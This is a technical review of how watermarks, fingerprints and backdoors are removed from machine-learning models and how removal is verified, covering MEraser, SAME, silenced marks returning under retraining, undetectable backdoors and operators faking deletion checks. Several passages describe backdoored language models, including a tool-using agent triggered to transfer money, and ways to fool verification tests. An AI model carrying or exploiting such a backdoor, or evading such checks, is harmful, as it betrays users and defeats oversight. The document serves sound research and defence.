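When a model stops giving the expected replies and also works badly, the tester can't tell whether the mark is gone or the model has only become worse at everything. Song and colleagues met this problem when they put a model marked with SAME through adversarial training, which uses deliberately disturbed inputs. When they asked the model, in the secret encoding, how iOS and Android phones differ, it replied, "The sum of the two numbers is 10." Its answer to the ordinary version of the question had become repetitive, so the strange reply could have come from general damage rather than the loss of the mark.

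### Five explanations for a silent, working model

If the target replies stop and everything else still works, the mark may have been erased. Four other explanations fit the same result.

| Explanation | What has happened | How a tester could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | The mark is no longer in the weights | The triggers fail on the bare weights, and keep failing after ordinary further training |
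| Silenced in the weights | Training has suppressed the replies but left the mark behind | The replies return after ordinary further training |
| Filtered | Software around the model blocks or rewrites the triggers or the replies | The bare weights still give the replies |
| Different model | The service runs a model that never carried the mark | Its other answers differ from the marked model's by more than retraining would explain |
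| Broken test | The triggers would not have worked anyway | The marked reference model gives no target replies either |

A broken test is the easiest to rule out, since the tester needs only the marked reference model. In *UTF*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2024) built a trigger and its target reply from tokens that models rarely see in training. For comparison, they also tried tokens picked at random from the whole vocabulary, and two of their four models, Vicuna 7B and Gemma 7B, never learned the reply. Anyone who tested either of these models after a removal attempt would have found no target replies, even though neither model ever had a working mark to remove.

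Software that rewrites text can hide a mark even if the operator installed the software for another purpose. In *The Shape of Ownership*, the researchers tested three models, leaving the weights unchanged. They either paraphrased each query before it reached the model or translated the replies into another language and back. Either method hid the instructional fingerprint and the 1,024-trigger mark of Nasery and colleagues on all three models. The hash-based mark of Russinovich and colleagues survived paraphrasing on all three, but translation hid it on one.

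The same paper has an example of a different model that behaves much like the marked one. The researchers trained new models on 1,000 answers collected from marked ones. Five of the six kinds of mark never appeared in the new models. These marks had never been in the new models' weights, so nobody had erased or silenced them. The sixth, the paper's own sentence-structure mark for mathematical answers, appeared in 57 of 100 test replies when only 5% of the training questions were mathematical, and was not detected when none were.

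### A standard from image classifiers

Research on image classifiers has an explicit standard for removal. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, surveyed 29 removal methods and tested 11 kinds of mark on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They count a mark as removed if the share of matching replies falls below a threshold and the classifier loses at most five percentage points of accuracy compared with the marked version.

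To set the thresholds, they generated 100 random sets of 100 triggers for each kind of mark. They measured the matches on 30 never-marked classifiers for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet. They then fitted a normal curve to the results and chose the value that a never-marked classifier would exceed 5% of the time.

| Kind of mark | Threshold on CIFAR-10 | Threshold on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract images with random labels (Adi and colleagues) | 15.0% | 0.7% |
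| Photographs with a secret pattern added | 7.2% | 0.2% |
| Frontier Stitching | 53.3% | 71.6% |
| Blackmarks | 62.3% | 80.7% |

The thresholds differ so much because the match rates of never-marked classifiers do. A classifier that guesses among ten classes matches about ten of 100 random labels. Frontier Stitching uses slightly altered photographs as triggers and the correct label as the target reply. Before marking, the classifier still labelled half of these altered photographs correctly, so many never-marked classifiers get them right too. A match rate of 60% on ImageNet is therefore no evidence of a Frontier Stitching mark, but it would be overwhelming evidence of a mark made from abstract images.

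To plot all the marks on one scale, Lukas and colleagues convert each match rate x, using the threshold θ for that mark, into

score = 0.5 + 0.5 (x − θ) / (1 − θ)

with negative values set to zero. A score below 0.5 means that the matches have fallen below the threshold. The scores can't be read as shares of working triggers. A score of 0.6 stands for a match rate of 32% with abstract images on CIFAR-10, and 85% with Blackmarks on ImageNet.

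Lukas and colleagues also describe removal as a game:

1. Someone trains two classifiers, and the owner plants a mark in one of them.
2. The adversary applies a removal method to the marked classifier.
3. A random choice decides whether the owner receives the treated classifier or the one that never carried a mark.
4. The owner runs the verification procedure to decide which it is.

The adversary wins if the owner is right only about half the time. This is easier than it sounds because the verification procedure gives only a yes or a no. Suppose a treated CIFAR-10 classifier returns the planted label on 14 of 100 triggers. The threshold is 15, so the procedure calls the classifier unmarked, as it does most classifiers that never carried a mark. The adversary wins, even though chance would produce only about ten matches and the 95% upper bound on the true match rate is 21%. With more triggers,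 an owner who compared the counts might be able to tell the treated classifier from one that never carried a mark.

The five-point allowance is also generous. The ImageNet classifiers started at about 75% accuracy, so one that could no longer recognise any image from 60 classes of average accuracy would still pass. Lukas and colleagues noticed that some classifiers lost one class entirely during marking, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. They recommend checking accuracy class by class.

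None of the eleven marks withstood every removal method. No single method removed all of them on both data sets, but transfer learning combined with label smoothing did. These results did not depend on the generous allowance for lost accuracy, since successful removals lowered accuracy by less than one point on CIFAR-10 and by at most about three on ImageNet.

Some of these removals left the mark in place. The criterion doesn't include a check of the weights, and one group of methods alters only the images that the classifier receives. On CIFAR-10, smoothing or reconstructing the input images defeated the marks made from abstract images, although the classifier's weights were unchanged. DeepSigns, a white-box mark that the owner reads from a network's internal activity, failed when the researchers reordered the neurons. Reordering doesn't change the classifier's outputs, and the mark's information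 is probably still there in a different order.

*Class-feature Watermark* (2025) similarly found that no existing removal method erased every mark it tested on image classifiers. Its own method pushed match rates below those of never-marked classifiers and kept accuracy within 1.15% of the original. That satisfies the 2021 criterion, but an owner playing the game could use a match rate well below the null rate to pick out the treated classifier.

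*Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) tested six methods for removing watermarks from generated images and found that the treated images remained easy to distinguish from clean ones. In a test of five of the methods, only one of 750 images lost its watermark, stayed faithful to the original and escaped a detector trained to spot removal. These traces of removal matter when someone claims that a model never carried a mark, but an owner who is retiring a mark can ignore them.

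### Auditing MEraser

Language-model research has had no comparable standard. In the 2026 version of their survey, Xu and colleagues said they knew of no earlier work that had systematically studied fingerprint removal or defined standard measures for testing fingerprints. Each paper has therefore set its own criteria. MEraser is a useful case because Zhang and colleagues report both trigger and function results.

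MEraser tests its removal method on three models and three kinds of mark: the instructional fingerprint, the rare-token mark of Cai and colleagues, and the hash-based mark. The method retrains a model in two stages, on 300 examples and then 600. The fingerprint success rate (FSR) began at 100% in all nine combinations of model and mark, fell to 0% after the first stage, and stayed there after the second. The table also gives perplexity.

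| Model | Mark | Marked | After first stage | After second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Instructional | 4.80 | 17.33 | 7.31 |
| Llama 2 7B | Rare-token | 9.31 | 5.35 | 4.48 |
| Llama 2 7B | Hash-based | 6.71 | 5.53 | 4.65 |
| Mistral 7B | Instructional | 4.09 | 15.85 | 6.87 |
| Mistral 7B | Rare-token | 5.01 | 8.01 | 4.12 |
| Mistral 7B | Hash-based | 5.11 | 5.87 | 4.00 |
| AmberChat 7B | Instructional | 4.26 | 25.2 | 9.10 |
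| AmberChat 7B | Rare-token | 7.62 | 8.08 | 5.01 |
| AmberChat 7B | Hash-based | 9.10 | 6.07 | 4.91 |

For the instructional fingerprint, the final perplexities are higher than those of the marked models by 52% on Llama 2, 68% on Mistral and 114% on AmberChat. Zhang and colleagues describe the final perplexities as close to those of the marked models, but few testers would choose a margin wide enough to allow these increases.

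The paper gives conflicting perplexity figures for the instructional fingerprint on Llama 2. Perplexity rises from 4.80 to 7.31 in the main results and in the comparison with fine-tuning and pruning, but only from 4.62 to 4.72 in the comparison with model merging. The larger increase shows serious damage, while the smaller one shows almost none. The higher figures are safer to use because they appear twice and fit the pattern in the other two models.

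For the other two marks, perplexity ended below that of the marked model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that marking had made these models overfit and that the later training corrected this. The tables give no perplexity for the models before marking, so they don't show whether the treated models returned to normal. Training Llama 2 on ordinary conversations also lowered its perplexity, from 4.80 to 3.85, while every trigger of the instructional fingerprint continued to work.

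The results are less favourable when measured by accuracy than by perplexity. Zhang and colleagues tested two of the Mistral models on three rounds of ANLI, a test of whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, and on two other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Rare-token mark, before and after | Hash-based mark, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 1 | 48.1% → 40.3% | 47.0% → 42.3% |
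| ANLI, round 2 | 43.3% → 41.6% | 42.9% → 41.7% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 44.8% → 39.7% | 44.7% → 41.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 46.8% → 42.4% | 43.6% → 43.0% |
| LAMBADA | 69.5% → 63.4% | 63.4% → 65.9% |
| Average | 50.5% → 45.5% | 48.3% → 46.8% |

The model with the rare-token mark lost more than five points on three of the five benchmarks, while its perplexity improved from 5.01 to 4.12. Its average loss was 5.02 points, slightly more than Lukas and colleagues allowed for image classifiers. The result also misses the MEraser paper's own target for a successful remover, which is to keep more than 90% of baseline accuracy. On the first and third rounds of ANLI, the model kept 84% and 89% of the marked model's accuracy. Using 1,000 examples instead of 600 in the second stage raised three of the four reported scores by one or two points and lowered the other by one.

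### How much evidence is behind 0%

An FSR of 0% is hard to interpret without the number of triggers. The hash-based mark had ten, according to the paper's appendix. Partial results such as 87.5% (seven of eight) suggest that the instructional fingerprint had eight, and *ForgetMark* also reports eight for its own copy. If the replies can be treated as a random sample, zero hits are consistent with a remaining rate of up to 26% with ten triggers and 31% with eight, at 95% confidence.

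The rare-token mark is harder to interpret. Results of 3.125% and 81.25% suggest 32 replies, which would lower the bound to 9%. But Cai and colleagues, whose software Zhang and colleagues used, planted just one trigger and repeated it in the training data, so the 32 replies may all be answers to the same trigger. If so, the bound applies only to that trigger. In another experiment, on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, the mark had an FSR of 89% before removal. That is not a multiple of 1/32, so the number of replies may have varied between experiments.

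Ordinary training accounts for some of the effect. On Llama 2, fine-tuning on 300 normal examples reduced the hash-based mark's FSR to 0%, with a perplexity of 4.38. MEraser did no better, also reaching 0% but with a slightly higher perplexity of 4.65. The rare-token mark kept an FSR of 75% after the same 300 examples but only 3.125% after 6,000 examples from another data set. The instructional fingerprint stayed at 100% in both cases. MEraser's advantage over ordinary training is therefore clearest for the instructional fingerprint, whose removal also increased perplexity the most.

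### Passing both tests with unchanged weights

Zhang and colleagues compared MEraser with two methods that don't alter the weights: CleanGen, which intervenes while a model generates text, and Token Forcing, which searches for planted replies. On Llama 2, they reported an FSR of 0% for all three marks with CleanGen. With Token Forcing, the FSR was 0% for the instructional and rare-token marks and 90% for the hash-based one. The table lists no perplexity for either method, with a note that they can't affect it because they don't modify the model.

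Five of these six results pass both parts of the test on the paper's two measures. But the mark was not removed in any of them, because the weights that hold it are unchanged.

The function result is also weaker than it looks, because perplexity calculated from unchanged weights doesn't describe the text users receive when CleanGen is running. Zhang and colleagues warn that CleanGen can remove correct knowledge if the second model it relies on differs from the original. A tester should therefore run the function test on the same deployed system as the trigger test, with CleanGen or any similar software switched on.

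Merging does change the weights, but its results vary between studies. Zhang and colleagues merged marked Llama 2 models with a mathematics model in equal parts. FSR fell to 0% for the instructional fingerprint but only to 80% for the hash-based mark. *ForgetMark* reports an FSR of 87.5% for the instructional fingerprint and 0% for the hash-based mark after an equal merge of two Mistral models by the same basic method. With a different merging method, the instructional fingerprint's FSR never fell below 62.5%, even when the marked model made up only a tenth of the mixture.

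The two studies used different models and planted the instructional fingerprint differently. The first trained all the weights, while the second trained a small set of added weights. Either difference might explain the reversal, so a published claim that merging removes a certain kind of mark can't replace a test on the model in question.

### Removal tests on SAME

Song and colleagues, a separate research group, later tested MEraser on a different kind of mark. They applied MEraser and another method, BEEAR, to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model marked with SAME. For each method, they used 500 examples for removal and 1,000 for recovery, without access to the secret embeddings. They then compared the model's replies to 500 new questions in the ordinary and secret encodings.

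BEEAR had little effect on either kind of reply, so the mark remained and the model still worked. Safety training based on human preferences had the same result. During MEraser's first stage, both kinds of reply became much worse. Both improved when the second stage repaired the model, although nobody had retrained it on the secret encoding. A tester who stopped after the first stage might have thought the mark was gone, even though it was working at the end of the second.

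In the earlier MEraser experiments, FSR stayed at 0% after the second stage. Song and colleagues attribute the recovery to SAME's design, which ties the secret encoding to the model's general ability to understand language. Repairing that ability would also repair the mark. A memorised trigger has no such link to the rest of the model's behaviour.

However, the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Song and colleagues scored the quality of replies in the secret encoding and did not report how often the fixed marker appeared after removal. They also used a different model and different training data. The published curves cover only SAME and include no conventional mark given the same treatment, which would show whether this version of MEraser was strong enough to remove anything.

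As a never-marked control, Song and colleagues fine-tuned an unmarked Qwen3 model on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, and then sent it questions in the secret encoding. Guessing between the two labels would give 50%, but the model scored 0%, presumably because its replies were not usable labels. The marked model scored 68% after similar training. Because the null rate is 0%, a treated model that scored 50% on this task would probably still carry the mark, even though guessing between the labels would give the same score.

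## What can remain in a model after its triggers fall silent

Even when a removal has changed the weights and the model passes both tests, the mark may only be suppressed. Ngo and colleagues saw weakened marks return in their experiments, which show when this can happen in image classifiers.

### Marks that returned without their triggers

Ngo and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-S, a small vision transformer, to classify CIFAR-10 images. They compared five marking schemes, including the original training method of Adi and colleagues. Of the other four, ROWBACK spreads the mark through the network's layers, EWE ties it to the classifier's ordinary task, and Certified and APP make it more resistant to changes in the weights. They tested ROWBACK and EWE only on ResNet-18.

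Each mark had 200 triggers of a single type: photographs with added noise, photographs with overlaid text, photographs with small changes calculated to mislead a classifier, or unrelated pictures of house numbers. In some runs all 200 triggers were labeled "airplane", and in others their labels varied.

The experiment had three stages:

1. Train and mark the classifier, using 70% of the available photographs.
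2. Fine-tune it for 50 passes through the other 30%, at a learning rate of 0.0001, 0.0005 or 0.001. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights.
3. Retrain it for 30 passes through the photographs from the first stage, without any triggers, and keep testing the triggers along the way.

Fine-tuning weakened the marks in all five schemes, and no scheme was consistently the most durable. The effect of the retraining depended on the type of trigger and on the learning rate in the second stage.

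| Triggers | After fine-tuning at the lowest rate | After fine-tuning at higher rates |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | Mark returned in every scheme, in some cases to 100% | No clear pattern, especially in ViT-S |
| Misleading small changes | Mark returned in every scheme | Sometimes returned at the middle rate |
| Unrelated pictures | Mark returned in every scheme | Rose in ResNet-18 but swung between low and high values; in ViT-S, clearest with APP |
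| Text written over photographs | Little return, and sometimes a further fall | Little return, and sometimes a further fall |

Ngo and colleagues suggest that the text triggers behaved differently because, apart from the text, they look like ordinary training photographs. Further training on such photographs therefore interferes with what the classifier learned about the triggers. House numbers have little in common with CIFAR-10 photographs, so the same training mostly doesn't affect what the classifier learned about them.

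Retraining did not strengthen the marks in classifiers rebuilt from a marked model's outputs. Ngo and colleagues labelled photographs with the marked classifier's answers and trained a new classifier on them. Some marks partly carried over. With house-number triggers, the rebuilt ResNet-18 gave the planted label for 69% of triggers under EWE but 18% under the method of Adi and colleagues. Retraining for thirty passes through the original photographs did not raise either figure.

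The paper explains both results with a loss landscape. Each setting of the weights is a point on a surface, and the height of the surface at that point is the size of the classifier's errors. Marking leaves the weights at the bottom of a basin where errors are low on both the photographs and the triggers. Gentle fine-tuning pushes the weights up one side. Training on the original photographs then lets them slide back to the bottom, where the triggers work again. Harsher fine-tuning can push the weights out of the basin, and the weights of a rebuilt classifier were never in it.

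Plots of the training paths make this explanation plausible but do not establish it. In most of them, the path turned sharply when retraining began and headed towards lower error on the triggers. But the plots reduce millions of weights to two dimensions, and the error shown at earlier points on a path does not always match the error that the researchers measured there.

Owners who expect routine updates to gradually remove a mark may be preserving it if those updates reuse old training data. When Ngo and colleagues mixed original photographs into the fine-tuning data, marks with noise or house-number triggers faded more slowly in ResNet-18, though not in ViT-S.

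### Retraining as an added test

A tester can use the same effect to look for a silenced mark by briefly retraining a copy of the treated model on clean data and checking whether the triggers start working again. The result is meaningful only if the tester also retrains a model that never carried the mark.

Ngo and colleagues do not report that control. They present it as an intuition that only a marked model should improve under retraining. They had already trained unmarked classifiers to compare accuracy on ordinary photographs, so the control would have taken only another 30 passes through the data. The control matters most when the triggers look alike and share one label. An unmarked classifier has to put pictures of house numbers into some CIFAR-10 class, and further training could move many of them into "airplane" together. The large swings in some runs make this hard to rule out.

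*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) applies a procedure for bringing back a class that an image classifier has forgotten. The procedure raised accuracy on the class from zero to an average of 32% over ten classes when the classifier had forgotten it through fine-tuning. It also raised accuracy to an average of 33% in classifiers retrained without the class, which had no knowledge of it to recover, so the procedure had created the ability rather than uncovered it.

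Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied a related problem, the unlearning of training examples. They made a ResNet-18 unlearn 500 unusual CIFAR-10 photographs, such as airplanes that are hard to recognise, and accuracy on those photographs fell to around 50%. For several unlearning methods, ten more passes through the remaining training data, without the 500, returned it to nearly 100%. They also ran the right control, a classifier trained from scratch without the 500 photographs, and its accuracy on them started just below 50% and stayed there. The recovery must therefore have come from something the unlearning had left in the weights.

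The experiment used correctly labelled photographs rather than planted replies, so it supports the reasoning behind the test more than any particular result about marks. The test was useless for typical airplanes because the classifier trained from scratch already got almost all of them right, which left no room for a recovery. It is useless for the same reason when a mark has a high null rate.

A reasonable procedure is as follows:

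1. Take copies of the treated model, the never-marked model and a marked model whose triggers have faded under ordinary training.
2. Retrain all three on the same clean data, with the same learning rate and number of steps.
3. Query the triggers every few steps, recording the target's probability as well as the replies where possible.
4. Compare the highest result for the treated model with the highest result for the never-marked one.

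The faded copy shows whether retraining can revive this mark at all. If its triggers still don't work after retraining, the same result in the treated model is only weak evidence that the mark is gone. The original training data is the best choice for the second step, because Siddiqui and colleagues saw a weaker recovery with photographs the classifier had not trained on.

Frequent queries matter because a mark may return and fade again. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that forgotten text in language models sometimes reappeared most strongly partway through further training. They also showed that comparisons can mislead when one model gets more training steps than another. However, frequent queries also raise the risk of a false alarm. Suppose an unmarked classifier has a 10% chance of giving the target label for each of 100 triggers. The chance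 of 16 or more hits is 4% in a single check, but the chance of this happening at least once in ten independent checks is 33%. Successive checks are not independent, so the real figure would be lower. Checking the control the same number of times allows for the effect without calculating it.

The test requires the weights, or at least a service that lets customers fine-tune the deployed model. Ngo and colleagues suggest using such a service or having an impartial third party do the retraining. Usually only the owner also has the never-marked model and the original data.

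If the triggers still don't work after retraining, the mark may be gone, or the retraining may have failed to revive a mark that is still there. The text triggers show that this failure can happen even under the most favourable settings. Another data set or a longer run might still bring the mark back.

A tester who has the weights can also measure how far the removal moved them. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the unlearning methods easiest to reverse had moved the weights least, while the most resistant methods had moved them further and reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs the most.

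For one kind of mark, this distance comes with a guarantee. Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, designed the scheme that Ngo and colleagues call Certified. The owner makes many copies of the model, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the weights of each, and takes the median share of triggers that still work. If a removal moves the weights by less than ε, the new median cannot fall below the original copies' result at the percentile

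Φ(−ε/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ε = σ this is the 16th percentile. If 84% of the marked model's noisy copies give at least 60% of the target labels, then any model within a distance of σ has a median of at least 60%. A treated model inside that distance still carries the mark by this measure, even if its triggers look silent when the tester queries it without noise. Moving further than σ proves nothing, since the guarantee only sets a minimum.

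Some studies retrain on data that contains the trigger, which is a different test from retraining on trigger-free data. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that 50 poisoned examples were enough to restore a backdoor after some defences, and takes this as a sign that those defences had only suppressed it. But poisoned examples can also teach a backdoor to a clean model, so the result would point to a remnant only if the backdoor returned faster than a never-marked model learned it.

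### Whether language models behave the same way

The evidence that silenced fingerprints or watermarks return in language models is limited. Most of it concerns forgotten facts or malicious backdoors, and few studies retrained a model after removing a fingerprint.

The effect is well documented for forgotten facts. Yoon and colleagues took a Llama 2 chat model that knew facts about 200 fictional authors, made it unlearn ten of them, and then trained it on harmless questions and answers. The form of this data mattered more than its subject. Questions about other authors' names brought back the forgotten names far more readily than questions about the forgotten authors' lives did. With one unlearning method, the questions about names restored forgotten names after a few steps, while the questions about lives restored nothing.

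This suggests that a retraining test for a fingerprint should use data in the format used to teach the model its triggers. The advice is hard to apply because a trigger's reply is deliberately unlike a normal one, whereas forgotten names and other authors' names are similar answers to similar questions. Training on trigger-like inputs with ordinary replies might therefore weaken the fingerprint further. A tester could run the test once with such data and once with general conversations.

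Research on backdoors has produced mixed results. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that could use tools. For example, an internet address from a certain range might make the model transfer money. They then planted a second, harmless backdoor to try to overwrite the first. Over 115 runs, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors.

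In some of the other runs, the old trigger still worked but set off the new backdoor's action. A tester who looked only for the original target reply would have missed this. Testers therefore need to compare replies to triggers with replies to similar inputs that were never triggers, and to look into any consistent difference, whatever its content.

Huang and colleagues next trained the model to ignore the second trigger, and the first backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. In one treated model, words related to the old trigger were still among the likely outputs at intermediate layers, although the final reply was normal. This is weak evidence of a surviving backdoor, because similar words had appeared when the backdoored model received a harmless address, and the researchers did not compare the results with a model that had never had a backdoor.

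In contrast, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports that inputs with and without the trigger became indistinguishable inside the model after treatment. Its plot shows activity along the direction the researchers had identified with the backdoor and along directions linked to refusal. Because the method removes the backdoor direction, the match there confirms that the edit took effect but cannot rule out traces elsewhere.

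Ordinary training may also be enough to remove a backdoor. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) found that later training on harmless code-generation data removed backdoors that made a model output a fixed cryptographic key, although the data had nothing to do with the trigger. The paper counted only exact copies of the key, so a model that still produced most of it would have been counted as clean.

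The closest thing to a retraining test for fingerprints is MEraser's second stage, during which FSR stayed at 0%. Zhang and colleagues also report 0% after removal for three more models, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. SAME, by contrast, recovered during that stage. The researchers did not in either case retrain a model whose mark they knew was only silenced, so MEraser's zeros could mean that the marks were gone or that 600 examples were too few to revive them.

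### Quantization as a second way to bring a mark back

Quantization can undo a removal without any training, because a small change to a weight may disappear in the rounding. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the spacing between the rounded values as

Δ = (w_max − w_min) / 2ᴺ

where w_max and w_min are the largest and smallest weights and N is the number of bits. Suppose the weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and a removal changes one of them by 0.001. With 4 bits, Δ is 0.0125, so there is about a 92% chance that the old and new weights round to the same value. With 8 bits, Δ is about 0.0008 and the two always round differently. If most of the changes vanish, the quantized treated model is almost the same as the quantized marked one.

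Results vary on whether quantization restores knowledge that a model was made to forget. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) cites earlier work in which quantization increased the supposedly forgotten knowledge a model retained by up to four times. In the paper's own attempt to replicate this, quantizing to 8 bits had no effect. Quantizing to 4 bits slightly increased recovery in one model, changed nothing in another and made a third forget more. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at either precision after its own unlearning method.

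Testing a quantized copy is still worthwhile because it takes little effort. The tester should also quantize the marked model, since quantization alone can hide a mark.

### Marks the tester does not know about

All these tests start from a list of triggers, so a buyer worried about an undisclosed mark can't use them to rule one out. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that in some cases no feasible test can detect such a mark.

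Their first construction works with any classifier and uses digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The seller adds a check to the classifier that reads one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's normal output. Random inputs will practically never contain a valid signature, so a buyer who can only query the classifier cannot tell it from the original.

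Even a buyer who can read the classifier's code cannot feasibly find an input that sets off the backdoor. The buyer may still notice the signature check, because the construction does not hide it. The proof assumes that the buyer has limited computing power and that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. Most of modern cryptography rests on the same assumption.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It covers only two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. The first layer's weights are random, and only the output layer is trained. The seller follows the agreed training procedure but tampers with the random numbers. Detecting this would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are too hard to solve in practice. Language models have many layers, and training changes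 all of them, so the proof doesn't extend to them. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept.

They also describe how any neural network can be rewritten as a slightly deeper one that gives the same outputs but that gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot change. Retraining such a network would leave a hidden backdoor intact. A tester who compared the weights before and after would at least see that the training had changed nothing, which would be a reason for suspicion.

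Marks that a model learns from examples are less secure in theory. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers triggers that follow a rule the model learns only from the labels in its training data. Anyone with as many labelled examples as the owner used can repeat the training and get a model that recognises the same triggers. So if the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the owner can't plant it this way either.

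Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave consistent results. When the rule depended on one secret position in a list of numbers, the marked models applied it to new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a second model learned it from examples with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined every position using secret weights, both did no better than guessing, at 50%. The marked models had memorised many of their training triggers but could not recognise new ones.

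That helps an owner who has lost the rule for a mark but kept enough examples, though it does little for a buyer, who has none. Kaneko also tried generating examples with an automated search of the marked model, which worked well for triggers made of a few required strings but mostly failed for those made of ten. The search needed the target reply, which a buyer looking for an undisclosed mark would not have.

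### Traces left by removal

A successful removal can still leave signs that it took place. The best evidence comes from watermarked images. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* trained a separate detector for each of six removal methods. With a target of 1% false alarms on clean images, every detector caught at least 99% of the treated images. The detectors still worked after the researchers removed differences in file format, size and metadata.

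A trace shows that someone processed the image, but not that the watermark is gone. One method removed the watermark from only 2 of 186 images, yet the detector for its traces flagged 99.8% of the images it had processed. Traces are also hard to hide for long. When researchers altered another method's images to fool the detector for that method, 99.97% went undetected, but a newly trained detector perfectly separated the altered images from clean ones.

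This only partly applies to models. The image detectors learned from tens of thousands of examples, made with removal methods that the researchers already knew. To train a similar detector for models, a tester would need many treated and untreated models, since each model is a single example. The study does not cover changes to a model's weights.

A tester who has the triggers has an advantage because they know which inputs to check. As in the verification game of Lukas and colleagues, the tester can detect a removal if the model gives the target replies less often than chance would predict, or if it gives the same reply to all strange inputs. With the weights, the tester can also check whether the model is unusually close to the marked one, which would suggest that it is a copy.

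The absence of traces proves little. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* shows that, under idealised assumptions, a remover could produce images statistically identical to clean ones. The equivalent for a model is retraining from scratch without the triggers, which leaves no mark and no sign that one was removed.

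## When the operator controls the test

A tester who queries a deployed service sees only what the operator sends back. The result is reliable only if the tested model is the one other users get, the operator treats test queries like any others, and the replies arrive unaltered. A tester with only black-box access has to assume that all three conditions hold.

### What a black-box test takes on trust

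The wrong model can answer a test even when the operator is honest. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of services that run a different model from the one they advertise, notes that a busy provider may send some requests to another version of the model. Suppose an owner has removed a mark, but one request in ten still reaches an old copy in which every trigger works. Ten queries would all miss that copy 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and thirty would 4% of the time.

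The same study covers deliberate substitution, including by operators that try to evade benchmark tests. Many triggers are at least as easy to recognise as benchmark questions. Operators can also suppress the target replies while leaving the mark in place, and an ordinary system prompt sometimes does this by accident.

Researchers studying fingerprints and watermarks long gave little thought to dishonest operators. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery and colleagues observed that "robust" usually meant only that a mark survived simple further training or a new system prompt. Xue and colleagues see a similar weakness in checks on data deletion, because a company can change how a model behaves without changing the information it stores. They add that a company could run several checks and publish only the favourable results.

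### Passing a deletion check dishonestly

The clearest demonstration comes from data deletion. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that has promised to delete some users' data by retraining its model from scratch, but wants to keep the benefit of the data. The company controls the whole training process. Users can check whether it kept its promise by planting triggers in their data and running the *Athena* test, or by asking for a record of the retraining and repeating each step.

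The record lists the weights wₜ, the batch of data dₜ and the update rule gₜ for every step t. It is valid if no batch contains deleted data and every step satisfies

‖wₜ − gₜ(wₜ₋₁, dₜ)‖ ≤ ε

where ε is a small allowance for numerical error.

The researchers tried two ways of cheating. In one, the company retrains without the deleted data but selects remaining examples to imitate that data's influence. In the other, it forges a retraining record from the record of the original training. The table shows how often planted triggers still produced their target label in classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers (SVHN).

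| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Result of the trigger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing deleted | 99.8% | 93.3% | 98.2% | Data still present |
| Honest retraining | 10.2% | 11.8% | 11.0% | Data deleted |
| Retraining on selected examples | 10.3% | 12.9% | 10.9% | Data deleted |
| Forged record | 99.5% | 91.4% | 98.1% | Data still present |

Retraining on selected examples passed both checks, and its record had no numerical error. The forged record had errors below 0.001 at most steps, so it could pass a check of the record that tolerates small errors, but the trigger test would almost certainly expose the forgery.

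The trigger test correctly showed whether the mark was gone on all four models. The model retrained on selected examples had never seen the triggers, so it carried no mark. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the influence of the users' genuine data was also gone. *SMS* (2025) raises the same problem for deletion methods that adjust a model instead of retraining it, because triggers can show whether the samples containing them are gone, but not whether the genuine samples are.

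The study gives only limited evidence that the selected examples preserved much of the deleted data's influence. On the deleted CIFAR-10 photographs, one type of classifier had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that gives each class equal weight) of 100 before deletion, 83.6 after honest retraining and at most 83.8 after dishonest retraining. A test that tries to recognise training data did no better than guessing on either retrained model. Cheating helped more when the deleted data was spread unevenly across classes, where the score on new photographs was 76.5 with the better selection method, against 65.2 after honest retraining. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the company gains relatively little from cheating, although they consider it extremely hard to detect. They tested only image classifiers, and only deletion by full retraining.

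*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) shows that a company can pass some checks without deleting anything. Its method produced deceptive responses while leaving the internal representations of image classifiers unchanged. Three checks based on outputs, none of which used planted triggers, accepted the supposed deletion of a whole class 97.0% of the time and of individual images 97.7% of the time.

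Their alternative, RUV, compares the original and treated models' internal activity on the deleted images and on similar images that should have stayed. It checks for four kinds of change, such as whether an image still has the same nearest neighbours inside the model. It accepts the deletion only if at least two kinds of change are clearly stronger for the deleted images than chance would explain. RUV accepted 98.9% of genuine class deletions and 94.9% of genuine image deletions, and rejected more than 99% of deceptive ones.

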